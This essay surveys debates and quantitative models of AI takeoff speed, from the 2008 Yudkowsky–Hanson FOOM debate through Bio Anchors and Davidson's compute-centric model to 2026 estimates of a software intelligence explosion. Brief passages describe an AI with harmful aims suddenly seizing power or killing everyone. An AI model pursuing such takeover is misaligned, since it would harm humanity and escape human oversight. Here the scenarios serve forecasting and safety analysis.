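The scaling laws give no reason to prefer a fifth power to a second or a twentieth. The relation between loss and task performance may not be smooth either. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got only about half of two-digit additions right, while the full model got nearly all of them right. With an exponent of 0.05, the full model's loss should be only about 12% lower.

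A scaling law describes what happens when people train bigger models by the same method. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI uses its new hardware to find better methods, which would change the scaling curve.

In 2008, one reader of "Hard Takeoff" doubted that an AI could do much of this to itself. The reader suspected that a working AI would consist mostly of a vast number of learned coefficients and connections, along with a fairly short program that people had already optimized well. Such an AI would gain little from rewriting the program and might not understand the learned part well enough to reorganize it. This describes GPT-3 better than anything in the post does. The reader accepted that an AI might still build a better successor, so the argument counts against self-modification more than against an intelligence explosion.

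### Scoring the debate in 2023

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), by the forum author 1a3orn, compared the roughly 700 pages of debate between Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues from 2008 to 2013 with what happened afterwards. 1a3orn looked for predictions for which strong evidence had since emerged, mostly ones that Hanson or Yudkowsky had made more than once, and asked whose followers would have been more surprised by the next fifteen years. 1a3orn admitted skimming parts of the text and thought missing an important statement was a more likely mistake than misjudging one.

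Yudkowsky won the argument over Cyc. Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge, but modern systems didn't need it. Cyc still had customers, and people could audit its conclusions in ways they couldn't audit a neural network's, but 1a3orn didn't think this made Hanson's prediction correct. Yudkowsky also won the argument over brain emulations, because AI had advanced considerably while emulations looked as distant as they had in 2008. 1a3orn gave this less weight, since Hanson had thought emulations only slightly more likely to come first and both men had been very unsure about dates.

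1a3orn judged that Hanson had been more right than Yudkowsky about compute. 1a3orn thought the most important thing about AlexNet was that its code ran on graphics cards, and that nearly all later progress in deep learning had depended on more compute. Anyone who believed Yudkowsky would have been extremely surprised by this. Even Keen Technologies, an AI startup that 1a3orn considered frugal, needed machines that would have been faster than every supercomputer of 2008, though only at the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better, though readers who cared a great deal about Cyc could call it a draw. The verdicts on whether AI systems would share what they learned, and on how much human knowledge they would need, were more controversial.

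The record on compute counts against Yudkowsky more than it counts for Hanson. Hanson wrote little about hardware, as 1a3orn noted, and never said how fast its use would grow. One commenter argued that Hanson's view implied intelligence would require custom engineering for many separate skills, not one simple network with a lot of compute. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint in September 2021, when he first talked with Ngo. He said that Hanson hadn't thought something like GPT-3 should exist, whereas he himself had pointed out that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". 1a3orn searched the book for "car" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument, though Yudkowsky did write in it that a humanlike AI would have to be able to learn many different jobs.

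Several commenters thought 1a3orn had undersold algorithms. One imagined sending either a shipment of H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chips at the time, or the 2017 transformer paper back to 2008, and thought the paper would help more. The commenter argued that people with a full recipe could have built a supercomputer from existing graphics cards and trained a model like the six-billion-parameter GPT-J in less than a year, but would have taken many years to get to GPT-3 if they had only the chips. 1a3orn admitted preferring the paper but asked what important system had ever worked without a lot of compute.

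The commenter's estimate holds up fairly well. GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, and a top graphics card of 2008 did just under 10¹² operations a second at best. At a third of that speed, training would have taken one card about 1,600 years. A few thousand cards could have trained it in a year, if engineers had found a way around the cards' small memories.

However, Yudkowsky's claim about a desktop computer from 2008 concerned running a mind, and another commenter pointed out that people could already run a trained language model on a laptop. The reply was that laptop-sized models were much worse than the big ones, and that Yudkowsky had presumably meant a mind that could also keep learning.

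One commenter thought that better algorithms had improved performance more than cheaper chips had. A second agreed, and said that algorithms had become 44 times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy between 2012 and 2020, but added that compute per training run had grown more than 10,000-fold because people were also spending far more. A third objected that the 44-fold figure came from one narrow task. By these figures, compute would account for about 70% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, and algorithms for about 30%. That share for algorithms is not negligible, but it is far below the near-total dominance Yudkowsky expected.

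Yudkowsky had accepted before 1a3orn's post that recent results depended on huge amounts of compute, much more than in 2008. In a passage that 1a3orn quotes from the discussions with Ngo, he blamed this on "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". 1a3orn paraphrased this as everyone being too stupid to program human-level AI on a 2008 computer. Yudkowsky also told Ngo that he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got general AI to run on a 1995 home computer, though coming close might take a hundred years or a thousand.

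Yudkowsky later supported international limits on big clusters of AI chips. 1a3orn took this as a sign that he had partly changed his mind, but someone who expects algorithms to keep lowering the hardware requirement can still want to limit hardware to gain time. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought that, under favourable conditions, governments that controlled all the AI chips might keep dangerous AI locked up for seven years, while better software cut the hardware needed to run it 44-fold. He worried about how long it would be before a new paradigm forced governments to control individual graphics cards as well.

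Yudkowsky may be right about what is possible in principle. A scaling law describes how one method performs, so it can't show the least compute that a mind needs. But forecasters need to know how much compute researchers will actually use when they first succeed, and Yudkowsky conceded much on that question. He called the researchers' limitations "also facts and often stable ones", and he thought that if AI came soon, it would probably still depend on heavy compute. In 2008 he had written that the hardware you need depends on how smart you are. Takeoff models later quantified that dependence by multiplying physical compute by software efficiency to get *effective compute*.

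## Takeoff models built on compute, 2018 to 2023

Modeling the speed of a takeoff requires first deciding what to measure. Bostrom, as AI Impacts notes, called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days, but nobody had agreed on when a takeoff begins or ends. In February 2018, the essay "Takeoff Speeds" by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that requires only figures for world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

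An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, about six times as fast as the world economy does now. Even in Christiano's slow takeoff, then, the world economy would grow faster than it ever has, and on Bostrom's scale the takeoff would probably count as moderate. Hanson's forecast might not meet Christiano's definition of slow, because an economy that jumps to monthly doubling within a few years has little time to complete a four-year doubling first.

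Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, restated the test as a ratio in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, the ratios between successive doubling times are 3 and 4. Davidson called a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. In the historical estimates he used, the ratios were between 2 and 3 for the later doublings up to 1913 and have been below 2 since then. A ratio above 4 looks plausible only around the invention of farming. This record is evidence for gradual change, but it contains few doublings, and no machine could replace human thought during any of them.

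Christiano argued mostly from engineering. A worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world a good deal, so he expected somebody to build the worse version first and profit from it. If one company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, another should have found it worthwhile to spend half as much six months earlier. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern and the gap between chimpanzees and humans the best counterexample. But evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers would aim for it from the start, so he expected AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly.

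### Is progress continuous?

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section and then argued with him about it. They released the transcript that November (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky agreed that every powerful system has precursors, but he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He argued that the Wright brothers' earlier machines weren't aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of the speed, and that no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year earlier.

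Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with the uranium pile again, in which $k = 0.999$ comes just before $k = 1.001$ but leads to a very different result. He argued that "before" could mean an hour or a month, and that Christiano needed it to mean years.

In this exchange, compute mainly magnifies a discovery. Yudkowsky imagined a laboratory that puts together the pieces of general intelligence and then makes the resulting system a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many graphics processors. Some of the system's thoughts might also run 10,000 times faster. This restates the hardware overhang argument of 2008, in which the insight also came first.

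Yudkowsky also rejected world output as a measure. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone more or less at once. He pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that regulators took up most of the time after that. An AI that could build houses cheaply would face the same laws that keep people from building them. On this view, AI could improve for years without causing world output to double in four years.

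Later that month, Christiano argued that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work, particularly in a large industry such as semiconductors, where many people are already looking for them. Although the debate made him sound more certain, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

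The examples can't settle the matter, because inventions and mature industries behave differently, and AI in 2021 was turning from a source of inventions into a mature industry. Yudkowsky and Christiano were also arguing about two things at once, how smoothly AI's abilities would improve and how soon the improvement would show up in the economy. Neither had a curve showing how much more investment it would take to get from a useful AI to a dangerous one.

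### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, had already built a forecast out of such investments. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually known as Bio Anchors, estimated when *transformative AI* would arrive. Cotra used the term for software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable.

Her first step was to estimate how much compute it would take to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020. Since nobody had done it, she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors:

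- The *lifetime anchor* is the computation a human brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for the brain, thirty years come to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median for this anchor was 10²⁸, which allows for machines being much less efficient learners than children.
- The *neural network anchors* start from a network that does roughly as much calculation per second as a brain, and add the cost of training it by the usual methods. They come in short, medium and long versions, and the median for the long one was about 10³⁸ FLOP.
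- The *genome anchor* starts from the amount of information in human DNA, and assumes that the AI needs years of experience for each thing it learns from.
- The *evolution anchor* is the computation in all the nervous systems in humanity's evolutionary history, most of which belonged to tiny worms. Its median was about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The three versions of the neural network anchor differ in their *horizon*, the time the network has to think about each training example before it can learn from the result. If the network does $f$ operations a second, thinks for $h$ seconds about each example and needs $D$ examples, training takes

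$$F = f\,h\,D.$$

A network might get feedback on how well it completed a sentence after ten seconds, but on how well it ran a project only after a month. That is about 260,000 times as long, so training the same network on the same number of examples takes about 260,000 times the compute.

Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. She then projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit. Hardware would halve in price about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly to around $200 billion and then grow at 3% a year. If $A$ is the efficiency of software relative to 2020, $H$ the number of FLOP a dollar buys and $S$ the money spent on the largest run, transformative AI becomes affordable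 once

$$A\,H\,S \geq F.$$

Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives the results as a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median earlier, to about 2040.

The method resembles Moravec's but improves on it in important ways. Moravec used the brain to estimate the computing power needed to run a mind, while most of Cotra's anchors concern the much larger amount of computation needed to train one. She also let budgets and algorithms change, and used a range of compute requirements instead of a single number. One reader of the draft compared the framework's role in AI forecasting to that of climate models in climate forecasting. The reader argued that someone who thought data mattered more than compute could still use the framework by raising the compute requirement and changing how quickly it falls. This flexibility is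 useful for comparing opinions, but the framework can also produce almost any date from suitable inputs.

### A requirement nobody can know

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach. He wrote his objection as a dialogue that begins in 1988, with an imaginary Yudkowsky doubting an imaginary Moravec's forecast. Later in the dialogue, the imaginary Yudkowsky has much the same argument with Open Philanthropy.

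His reason was that the compute an AI needs depends on its algorithms, which nobody can know in advance. He had given up Moravec's arithmetic by 2008 for the same reason. He thought people could predict that somebody would eventually build human-level AI, much as some had predicted aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, but not when. In his view, a long report full of alternative calculations would only make readers trust the date more than they should. He also believed, for separate reasons, that Cotra's dates were too late.

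Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered within the month. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021), he argued that most of the criticism was directed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made, such as that people would build transformative AI by scaling up the methods of 2020. He titled another post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If existing methods would work with enough compute, then a better method can only bring the date forward. He granted that Bio Anchors gave people who expected AI soon for other reasons no grounds to change their minds.

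This answers a good part of the objection. If the known algorithm works, the possibility of an unknown one mainly means that the compute requirement could be lower. But getting the known algorithm to work may take more compute than estimated. Rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating the animals' world as well as their nervous systems, and simulating that world might take far more computing resources than storing the text used to train language models. The upper bound is therefore only approximate, and the dialogue itself raises the possibility that people who don't know how to build a mind will use more compute than nature did.

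Karnofsky's reply also changes what Cotra's median means. If her calculation is a bound, the chance of transformative AI by 2052 is at least 50%, and the calculation can't show how much earlier it might come. This reading conflicts much less with Yudkowsky's view than the tone of the argument suggests.

Bio Anchors' timelines did turn out to be too long, though not because a new paradigm had replaced deep learning. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander mostly blames the estimate of algorithmic progress, the input Cotra had written that she spent the least time on. Her main evidence was a 44-fold drop in the compute needed to train an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy, which implied a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly measure how close they are to it, as they can with an image test.

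Alexander cites John Crox, who compared these forecasts in 2025 with data that Epoch AI, a research group, had collected. Cotra's assumptions implied that the compute in the largest runs, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It had grown about 10.7-fold. Algorithms had become three times as efficient each year, against the 1.3 times she expected. From GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's range is roughly twelve orders of magnitude, so the two rates give

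$$\frac{12}{\log_{10}3.6}\approx 22\ \text{years} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{12}{\log_{10}10.7}\approx 12\ \text{years}.$$

At the slower rate, the requirement itself would have to fall by more than five orders of magnitude to make the same ten-year difference. The argument over worms and brains had distracted from an input that mattered at least as much.

### From a date to a duration

In Cotra's calculation, hardware and software improve at rates that don't depend on what AI can already do. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson let AI help with the improvements. He asked how many years would pass between the point at which AI could readily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks and the point at which it could take over every one.

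He weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably put the AI to work within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. People earn about half of the world's $100 trillion output, so AI at the starting point, able to do a fifth of their work, would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

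The definition concerns what AI could do, so it separates two questions that Yudkowsky and Christiano had treated as one. Davidson called them *capabilities takeoff* and *impact takeoff*. In his extreme case, regulation keeps AI from having any economic effect until a system with harmful aims suddenly takes power by force. This is close to what Yudkowsky expected, and it could happen after years of continuous improvement in AI's abilities.

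The model's main quantity is *effective compute*, the product that Cotra had compared with her requirement:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{dollars}.$$

Software has a value of 1 in 2020 and doubles whenever researchers need half as much compute for the same result. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million on a training run in 2020, and a dollar buys 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is what an Nvidia A100 chip does in an hour at 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run uses

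$$1 \times 3.6\times10^{17} \times 10^{7} = 3.6\times10^{24}\ \text{effective FLOP}.$$

Some years later, software is ten times as efficient, a dollar buys four times as much and the laboratory spends $1 billion:

$$10 \times 1.44\times10^{18} \times 10^{9} = 1.44\times10^{28}\ \text{effective FLOP}.$$

Physical compute has grown 400-fold and effective compute 4,000-fold. The effective compute calculation treats a new algorithm and a larger cluster of chips as interchangeable, so the model can represent the insights Yudkowsky emphasized only as multipliers on compute.

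Davidson also had to estimate how much effective compute each milestone requires. His best guess was 10³⁶ FLOP for AI that can do every cognitive task and 10³² for AI that can do 20% of them. The gap between these requirements, a factor of 10,000, is an input to the model, and he considered factors from about 10 to 10⁸ possible. The model interpolates the requirements for percentages between 20 and 100.

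### Research without AI's help

Davidson first estimated how fast people would cross the gap if they built these AIs but never put them to work. He assumed investors would "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. After that, world spending on AI chips would double every three years, and the share of those chips used in the largest training run would triple each year until it reached a ceiling.

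Hardware and software improve through research, with diminishing returns. Davidson used a kind of growth model in which progress depends on all the research anyone has done so far. If $R_H$ and $R_A$ are cumulative spending on hardware and software research, his estimates from past data amount to

$$H \propto R_H^{5}, \qquad A \propto R_A^{1.25}.$$

Each time cumulative research spending doubles, hardware's price performance doubles five times and software's efficiency doubles 1.25 times. The 1.25 figure is called the returns to software research. If researchers spend the same amount each year, the cumulative total takes longer and longer to double, so progress slows. They have to keep spending more to maintain a steady pace. When the total for software grows at 25% a year, software efficiency improves at about 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years.

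Extra research spending improves hardware only slowly. Davidson expected growth in annual spending on hardware research to rise from 5% to 17% a year. But the cumulative total includes decades of earlier research, so its growth rate doesn't pass 10% for about eight years. He therefore expected the compute a dollar buys to double about every three years at first, and faster later.

Together, these trends raise effective compute about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold a year once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. At that pace, crossing the gap takes around eight years. The full model adds delays and bottlenecks that lengthen the period to about twelve years.

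### AI joins the research

The next step was to put the AIs to work. Suppose AI can do a fraction $x$ of all tasks. People then move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets more labour. In a simplified form that ignores machines and buildings, output is

$$Y=\left[(1-x)\left(\frac{L}{1-x}\right)^{\rho}+x\left(\frac{M}{x}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},$$

where $L$ is human labour and $M$ is AI labour in the same units. The number $\rho$ describes how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If $\rho$ is very negative, output depends almost entirely on whichever task is going worst. Davidson's best guess was −0.5.

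Automating a fraction $x$ of tasks raises output by a factor of $1/(1-x)$ if AIs only match the human effort on each task, and by $1/(1-x)^3$ if there are unlimited AIs. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight. The range is about 1.25 to 2 for a fifth of tasks and 4 to 64 for three quarters. People are a severe bottleneck at first and a much smaller one near full automation.

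The same reasoning applies to research, except that Davidson also assumed some of the work always requires physical resources, such as laboratory equipment for hardware research and computing power for software experiments. His "wild guess" was that an unlimited number of AIs doing all the thinking in hardware research would speed up progress about a hundredfold without more equipment.

The simulation repeats a short cycle:

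1. Multiply software, FLOP per dollar and dollars to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Use the result to find what share of tasks AI can do.
3. Add the AIs' work to the human work in hardware research, software research and the rest of the economy.
4. Work out how much hardware, software and spending increase, and start again.

AI thus raises all three factors of effective compute, including spending on chips, which rises as AI makes the economy richer. Davidson assumed that AI research would be somewhat easier to automate than other work. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the January 2023 post introducing his draft, he supposed that AI might do 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research when it could do 20% of those in the whole economy. That would make research about 1.8 times as fast. Over the whole period, AI's help shortens the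 takeoff from twelve years to about five.

Yudkowsky had asked in 2013 for curves that connect investment with ability, and Davidson described his report as one possible quantitative version of that project. The report also provides an answer to Shulman and Sandberg, who in 2010 expected few copies of the first human-level AI if hardware was the last thing to become ready. Training an AI takes far more compute than running it, so a world with barely enough compute to train one could still run many copies. With Davidson's best guesses, the world could run about ten trillion copies by the time anyone had trained an AI that could do every cognitive task.

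Davidson concluded that AI would probably go from matching human professionals at every cognitive task to greatly surpassing them in under a year. In one rough estimate, he assumed that doubling software efficiency would by then take four million researcher-years, a hundred times as much work as when he was writing. A hundred million AI researchers could double it in about a month, allowing for some friction. The estimate depends on that many researchers being able to work usefully at once.

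### Three years

The five-year result came from a single set of guesses, so Davidson didn't take it as his forecast. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes 10,000 simulations in which Epoch AI varied the guesses at random, and a website where readers can enter their own. Davidson had the program redraw most of the inputs if they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This removed many of the combinations with a low final requirement and a wide gap, and the median gap fell from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. Partly for that reason, the median takeoff was about three years.

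| Years from 20% to 100% | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cognitive tasks, simulations | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Tasks in hardware and software research, simulations | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| All cognitive tasks, Davidson's own estimate | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

Takeoff looks slower for research tasks because AI can do 20% of them earlier, when it isn't yet helping much. The figures exclude simulations in which AI couldn't do every task by 2100.

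In the model, a three-year takeoff needs no sudden jump, because AI improves continuously with effective compute, which rises very fast. This is compatible with Christiano's argument that better systems will have worse predecessors, but there may not be much time to learn from those predecessors. By Christiano's own test, the result is between a slow and a fast takeoff, because Davidson expected the time the economy takes to double to fall to a third or a quarter of its previous length a couple of times.

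To find out which inputs mattered most, Davidson changed each from a cautious value to an aggressive one and left the others alone. Epoch AI called this a superficial sensitivity analysis. He ranked the inputs as follows:

1. the compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task
2. the gap between that requirement and the one for 20% of tasks
3. how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time
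4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how badly the tasks AI can't do hold up research
7. how far an AI can make up for less training by thinking for longer

Yudkowsky thought nobody could know the first item, the amount of compute needed to train AI capable of full automation. Davidson took his distribution for it from Bio Anchors, with small changes. When he lowered its median from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap between the compute needed for partial automation and for full automation. It also means that the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so a company can speed up progress just by using more of them.

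Karnofsky's defence of Bio Anchors doesn't apply to its use in a takeoff model. An upper bound on the requirement helps to show the latest date by which AI should arrive, but a takeoff model needs an accurate estimate of the requirement. If Davidson's requirement is far too high, his estimate of three years is probably too long.

Davidson's model also clears up a dispute from 2021. Christiano had said that a slower takeoff means AI affects the world sooner, and Yudkowsky had called this framing disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect powerful AI later. Both patterns appear in the model. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap between useful AI and full automation puts useful AI within reach earlier, and that AI speeds up the rest of the work. In that case, shortening the takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years.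 But if people disagree about the requirement, those who think AI is easier to build should expect it both sooner and with a faster takeoff.

### What Davidson left out

Davidson listed many limitations of his model. He assumed that some amount of compute would have been enough to build AI with the ideas of 2020, and that all later discoveries only lower that amount. He left out data and training environments, which could slow progress if they are hard to collect or speed it up if they aren't. In the model, AIs start work as soon as they are ready, and people whose tasks they take over move to new ones at once. The assumptions about investment are rough because Davidson didn't model why companies invest. He could estimate when AI might add $10 trillion to the economy, but not when it might become better than people at persuasion or deception.

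He also assumed that AI ability rises continuously with research. He put the chance of a substantial jump around the human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate in one step, at about 6%. Because such a jump could carry AI across even a wide gap very quickly, he added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff in under a year. He stretched the rest of the distribution by about 30% to allow for delays in collecting data, putting AIs to work and moving people to other tasks. His median stayed at about three years, with a 10% chance of a takeoff in less than four months and a 10% chance of one lasting more than twenty years.

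## Software progress inside the compute models, 2024 to 2026

In Davidson's 2023 model, AI speeds up chips, software and spending together. But chip factories take years to build, while an AI company can run better software on its existing chips almost immediately. By 2025, much of the argument about takeoff concerned a simpler case, in which the number of chips stays fixed and only the software improves. If AI running on those chips could keep accelerating its own progress, the result would be a *software intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky had described something similar in "Hard Takeoff", but without a quantity that anyone could estimate. In the newer models, that quantity was software efficiency, measured in units of compute as in Davidson's model.

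### When each doubling pays for the next

The models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces growth. With $S$ as software efficiency and $R$ as the research effort at a given time,

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta},$$

where $a$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is the return to more research effort. If it equals 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how fast ideas get harder to find. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same research effort improves software at half the percentage rate once the software is four times as efficient.

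Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ is proportional to $S$. The growth rate of software is then

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Growth speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and slows down if $\lambda$ is smaller. The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is the *returns to software research*, which Davidson put at 1.25 in 2023. Each doubling of $S$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before.

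Take $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so that $r = 1.2$. Each doubling takes $2^{-0.1} \approx 0.933$ times as long as the last, or about 7% less time. In units of the first doubling time, the whole series adds up to

$$1 + 0.933 + 0.933^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.933} \approx 15.$$

If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into seven and a half years, though real software would reach some limit before then. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and the same $\beta$, $r$ is 0.8. Software still improves forever, but each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

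After only two or three doublings, a laboratory would have trouble telling whether $r$ was 1.2 or 0.8. The difference is larger after ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, which would take about 7.5 times the first doubling time if $r$ is 1.2 and about 14 times if it is 0.8. By then the pace of improvement has doubled in the first case and halved in the second.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast software had improved in several fields with how fast research effort had grown. Their estimates of the ratio, $r$, ran from about 1 to 4, and they concluded that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. AI researchers would still need time and chips to run experiments and train new models, which could slow the loop. Eth and Davidson argued that better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for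 experiments and training runs, so those could speed up as well.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) then tried to estimate the size of the explosion. They imagined an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each as capable as the person and 30 times as fast. This would multiply research labour by 900, but they expected software progress to become only about eight times as fast at first, with a range from 2 to 32. They put $r$ between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which gave about a 60% chance that progress would then accelerate further.

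In their version, research needs both thinking and chips for experiments. If $\alpha$ is the exponent on thinking, then

$$r = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first example's $r$ drops from 1.2 to 0.6. A fixed supply of chips for experiments can therefore turn an explosion into a slowdown even if ideas are no harder to find. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes an adjustment for this.

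They also assumed that software efficiency can improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten before it reaches a limit, and lowered $r$ by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency so that it reached zero at the limit. Suppose the limit is ten powers of ten away and $r$ starts at 1.2. Then $r$ falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, after five or six doublings, when software is about 45 times as efficient as at the start. Progress accelerates until that point and then slows.

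Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that AI would fit more than three years of recent progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten. The first figure depends heavily on the initial speed-up. They credited software with half of recent progress, so software improving at eight times its old pace would give four years of overall progress in a year even if $r$ were exactly 1. Their estimate of the speed-up came partly from surveys of AI researchers. One reader complained that some inputs came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that the formal presentation would make such numbers look like evidence.

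### Measuring the returns

If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, $g_S$ and $g_R$, the equation implies $\lambda g_R = \beta g_S$, so

$$r = \frac{g_S}{g_R}.$$

In principle, anyone who can measure the two growth rates can calculate $r$. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected estimates of the first one. The lowest had software becoming 1.5 times as efficient each year, for small training runs, and the highest had it becoming ten times as efficient, counting improvements at every stage of training. A much-used estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) was threefold. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that research effort had also been growing about threefold a year, since laboratories' staff and chips both had. On that assumption, the lowest estimate gives

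$$r = \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 3} \approx 0.4,$$

the middle one gives exactly 1, and the highest gives about 2.1. The choice of estimate decides whether there is an explosion.

Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) calculated $r$ for chess programs, and Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) calculated it for language models and computer vision. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these figures with a new estimate based mainly on the falling cost of running AI models, rather than training them.

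| Estimate | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| AI research on fixed chips (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Mainly the cost of running AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates in the table are close to the narrow "keyhole" for gradual progress that Yudkowsky thought unlikely in 2008. The ranges also include slowdowns and rapid explosions, so the estimates don't show that progress would be gradual, but they make it harder to dismiss that possibility simply because it is narrow.

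Tadepalli also thought a single $r$ left out something important, because in Jones's equation enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divided research into tasks and asked how quickly AI gets cheaper at the tasks it can already do and how quickly it takes over the remaining human tasks.

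AI has to both get more efficient and learn new tasks fast enough. If it only gets more efficient, the tasks it can't do will eventually hold back progress. If it only learns more tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. The first condition is the familiar requirement that $r$ be above 1. For the second, Tadepalli used the *time horizon* measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR had found it doubling every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimated from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people.

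By this measure, capability was improving more than fast enough, with returns of 3.45 against a threshold of 1. Efficiency was barely fast enough, at 1.07. When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random, both were fast enough in 49% of cases, though he warned that this wasn't the probability of an explosion. Better knowledge of how fast efficiency was improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. The calculation leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments, and it assumes that the long tasks in real AI research are distributed like those in METR's tests.

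### Chips for experiments

An AI company with a million automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Whether a shortage of chips would slow progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the company can make up for scarce chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If it is below 1, extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do.

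Suppose research depends equally on labour and chips, and a company multiplies its labour by 1,000 without adding chips. If $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips, is 2.58, the company's effective research effort rises about 330-fold. It rises 32-fold if $\sigma$ is 1, twofold if $\sigma$ is 0.5, and not at all if $\sigma$ is zero.

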